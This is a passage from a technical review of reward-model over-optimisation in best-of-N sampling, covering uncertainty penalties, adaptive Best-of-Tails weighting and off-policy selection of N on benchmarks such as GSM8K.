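The penalty greatly reduced over-optimisation on GSM8K, although accuracy still fell by 1.5 percentage points from its peak. Yu and colleagues report a relative gain of 15.5% over the reward model's final accuracy, comparing the combined method's best result with the reward model's result at $N = 512$. When both use $N = 512$, the combined method is 9.6 percentage points more accurate.

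On the other two tasks, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model's score worked best. This suggests that much of the gain comes from avoiding odd answers rather than from correcting a useful score for its uncertainty. In one example, a long, wrong answer ignored the required format. The reward model ranked it near the top of 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better formatting, which matters when a program checks the final answer.

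The reward model's features also worked better than a randomly initialised network's, giving 81.0% on GSM8K at $N = 512$ against at most 74.9%. Larger predictors reproduced the features more accurately but led to worse selections. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the predictors also becoming accurate on unusual answers.

Yu and colleagues call InferenceTimePessimism too conservative because it penalises all departures from the base model's distribution alike. The result for Mistral-7B with ARMO-RM somewhat supports this view. But InferenceTimePessimism needs only scores and sampled answers, and its guarantee covers any reward model with the stated average error. The newer penalty also uses the reward model's internal features. It can therefore do better when unfamiliar features accompany errors, but it could fail if the reward model overrates answers that look ordinary.

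### Adapting caution to the scores

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that the right amount of caution varies between prompts and can be determined from the scores. For scores between 0 and 1, they assume that the share of answers scoring within $u$ of the maximum is $u^{1/\kappa}$. At $\kappa = 10$, about 79% of answers score above 0.9, and at $\kappa = 0.1$, only one in ten billion does. They call the first case heavy-tailed, but the term here refers to how common high scores are, not to heavy-tailed errors as in the theorems discussed earlier.

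Their method estimates $\kappa$ from the highest $\sqrt N$ scores and uses it to set a parameter $\alpha$ between 1 and 2. It then picks an answer at random, with weights proportional to

$$\left[1 + (\alpha - 1)\frac{\hat r}{\lambda}\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)} .$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this weighting becomes the exponential one given by a KL penalty. At $\alpha = 2$, the weight rises linearly with the score. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an answer scoring 1 has 148 times the weight of one scoring 0.5 under the exponential weighting, 2.9 times at $\alpha = 1.5$ and 1.8 times at $\alpha = 2$. The method is more cautious when many answers score near the top.

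The argument for this compares only upper bounds on regret, and the scores cannot show whether the reward model is right. For example, an easy question may have many high-scoring answers because nearly all the answers are correct, and aggressive selection is then harmless.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH with three language models, four reward models and $N$ up to 1,024. They also tested it on AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended prompts, with a second reward model as the judge. Best-of-N often peaked and then declined, while the straight-line rule stopped improving early. The adaptive method generally reached a higher true reward than the straight-line rule and avoided the decline.

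They treat the straight-line rule as equivalent to InferenceTimePessimism, but their formula is milder because it has no moving threshold. The formula covers only the part of the chi-squared family where $\beta$ is at least the average score. For the five kinds of answer in the earlier example, the straight-line rule returns the highest-scoring kind at most 35% of the time, while InferenceTimePessimism with $\beta = 0.1$ returns it 80% of the time. This difference may explain why the rule looked so conservative, so the results are better evidence against very mild selection than against the chi-squared penalty in general.

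### Choosing N from logged results

Each of these rules has a setting whose best value depends on how inaccurate the reward model is, and we cannot measure that inaccuracy from the model's scores alone. Schweisthal and colleagues instead choose $N$ for ordinary best-of-N using a log of prompts, with one answer to each prompt and the true reward of that answer. This is a form of off-policy evaluation. The usual weights for it require the probability of each complete answer, which many commercial services do not provide.

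For best-of-N, the ratio of probabilities depends only on an answer's rank. If an answer scores higher than a share $F$ of the base model's answers and exact ties are negligible, best-of-N makes it

$$N F^{N-1}$$

times as likely as the base model does. The other $N - 1$ draws must all score lower, and the answer could be any one of the $N$ draws. With $N = 8$, an answer at the 90th percentile has a weight of 3.8 and a median answer has a weight of 0.06. Extra samples from the base model are enough to estimate $F$.

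Schweisthal and colleagues use these weights in a doubly robust estimate, which corrects a model's predicted rewards with the logged ones. In a simulation with a poor reward predictor and $N = 256$, the average error was 0.37 using the predictor alone and 0.003 using the doubly robust estimate. The doubly robust estimate's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94% of the time.

They then compare two ways to choose $N$. The first picks the value with the highest estimated reward. The second computes a lower confidence bound on each candidate's improvement over the base model and picks the value with the highest bound. If no bound is positive, it picks $N = 1$, which is the base model itself. The bounds hold for all candidates simultaneously, so with a long enough log, the chosen $N$ is no worse than the base model with a probability of about 95%, or whatever level the user sets.

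On GSM8K, with Qwen3.5-4B as the language model and OASST as the reward model, always using $N = 256$ often did worse than the base model. Choosing the highest estimated reward did worse than the base model less often, and using the lower bound did so even less often.

This approach makes no assumption about the tails of the scores or the reward model's average error, but it requires true rewards for a sample of answers and sets a single $N$ for all prompts. It also becomes imprecise at large $N$. The average squared weight is $N^2/(2N-1)$, or about $N/2$, so at $N = 256$ a log of 1,000 answers gives about as much information as eight equally weighted ones if the predicted rewards don't help. A lower bound based on so little evidence will usually rule out a large $N$, even when that $N$ would improve the answers.
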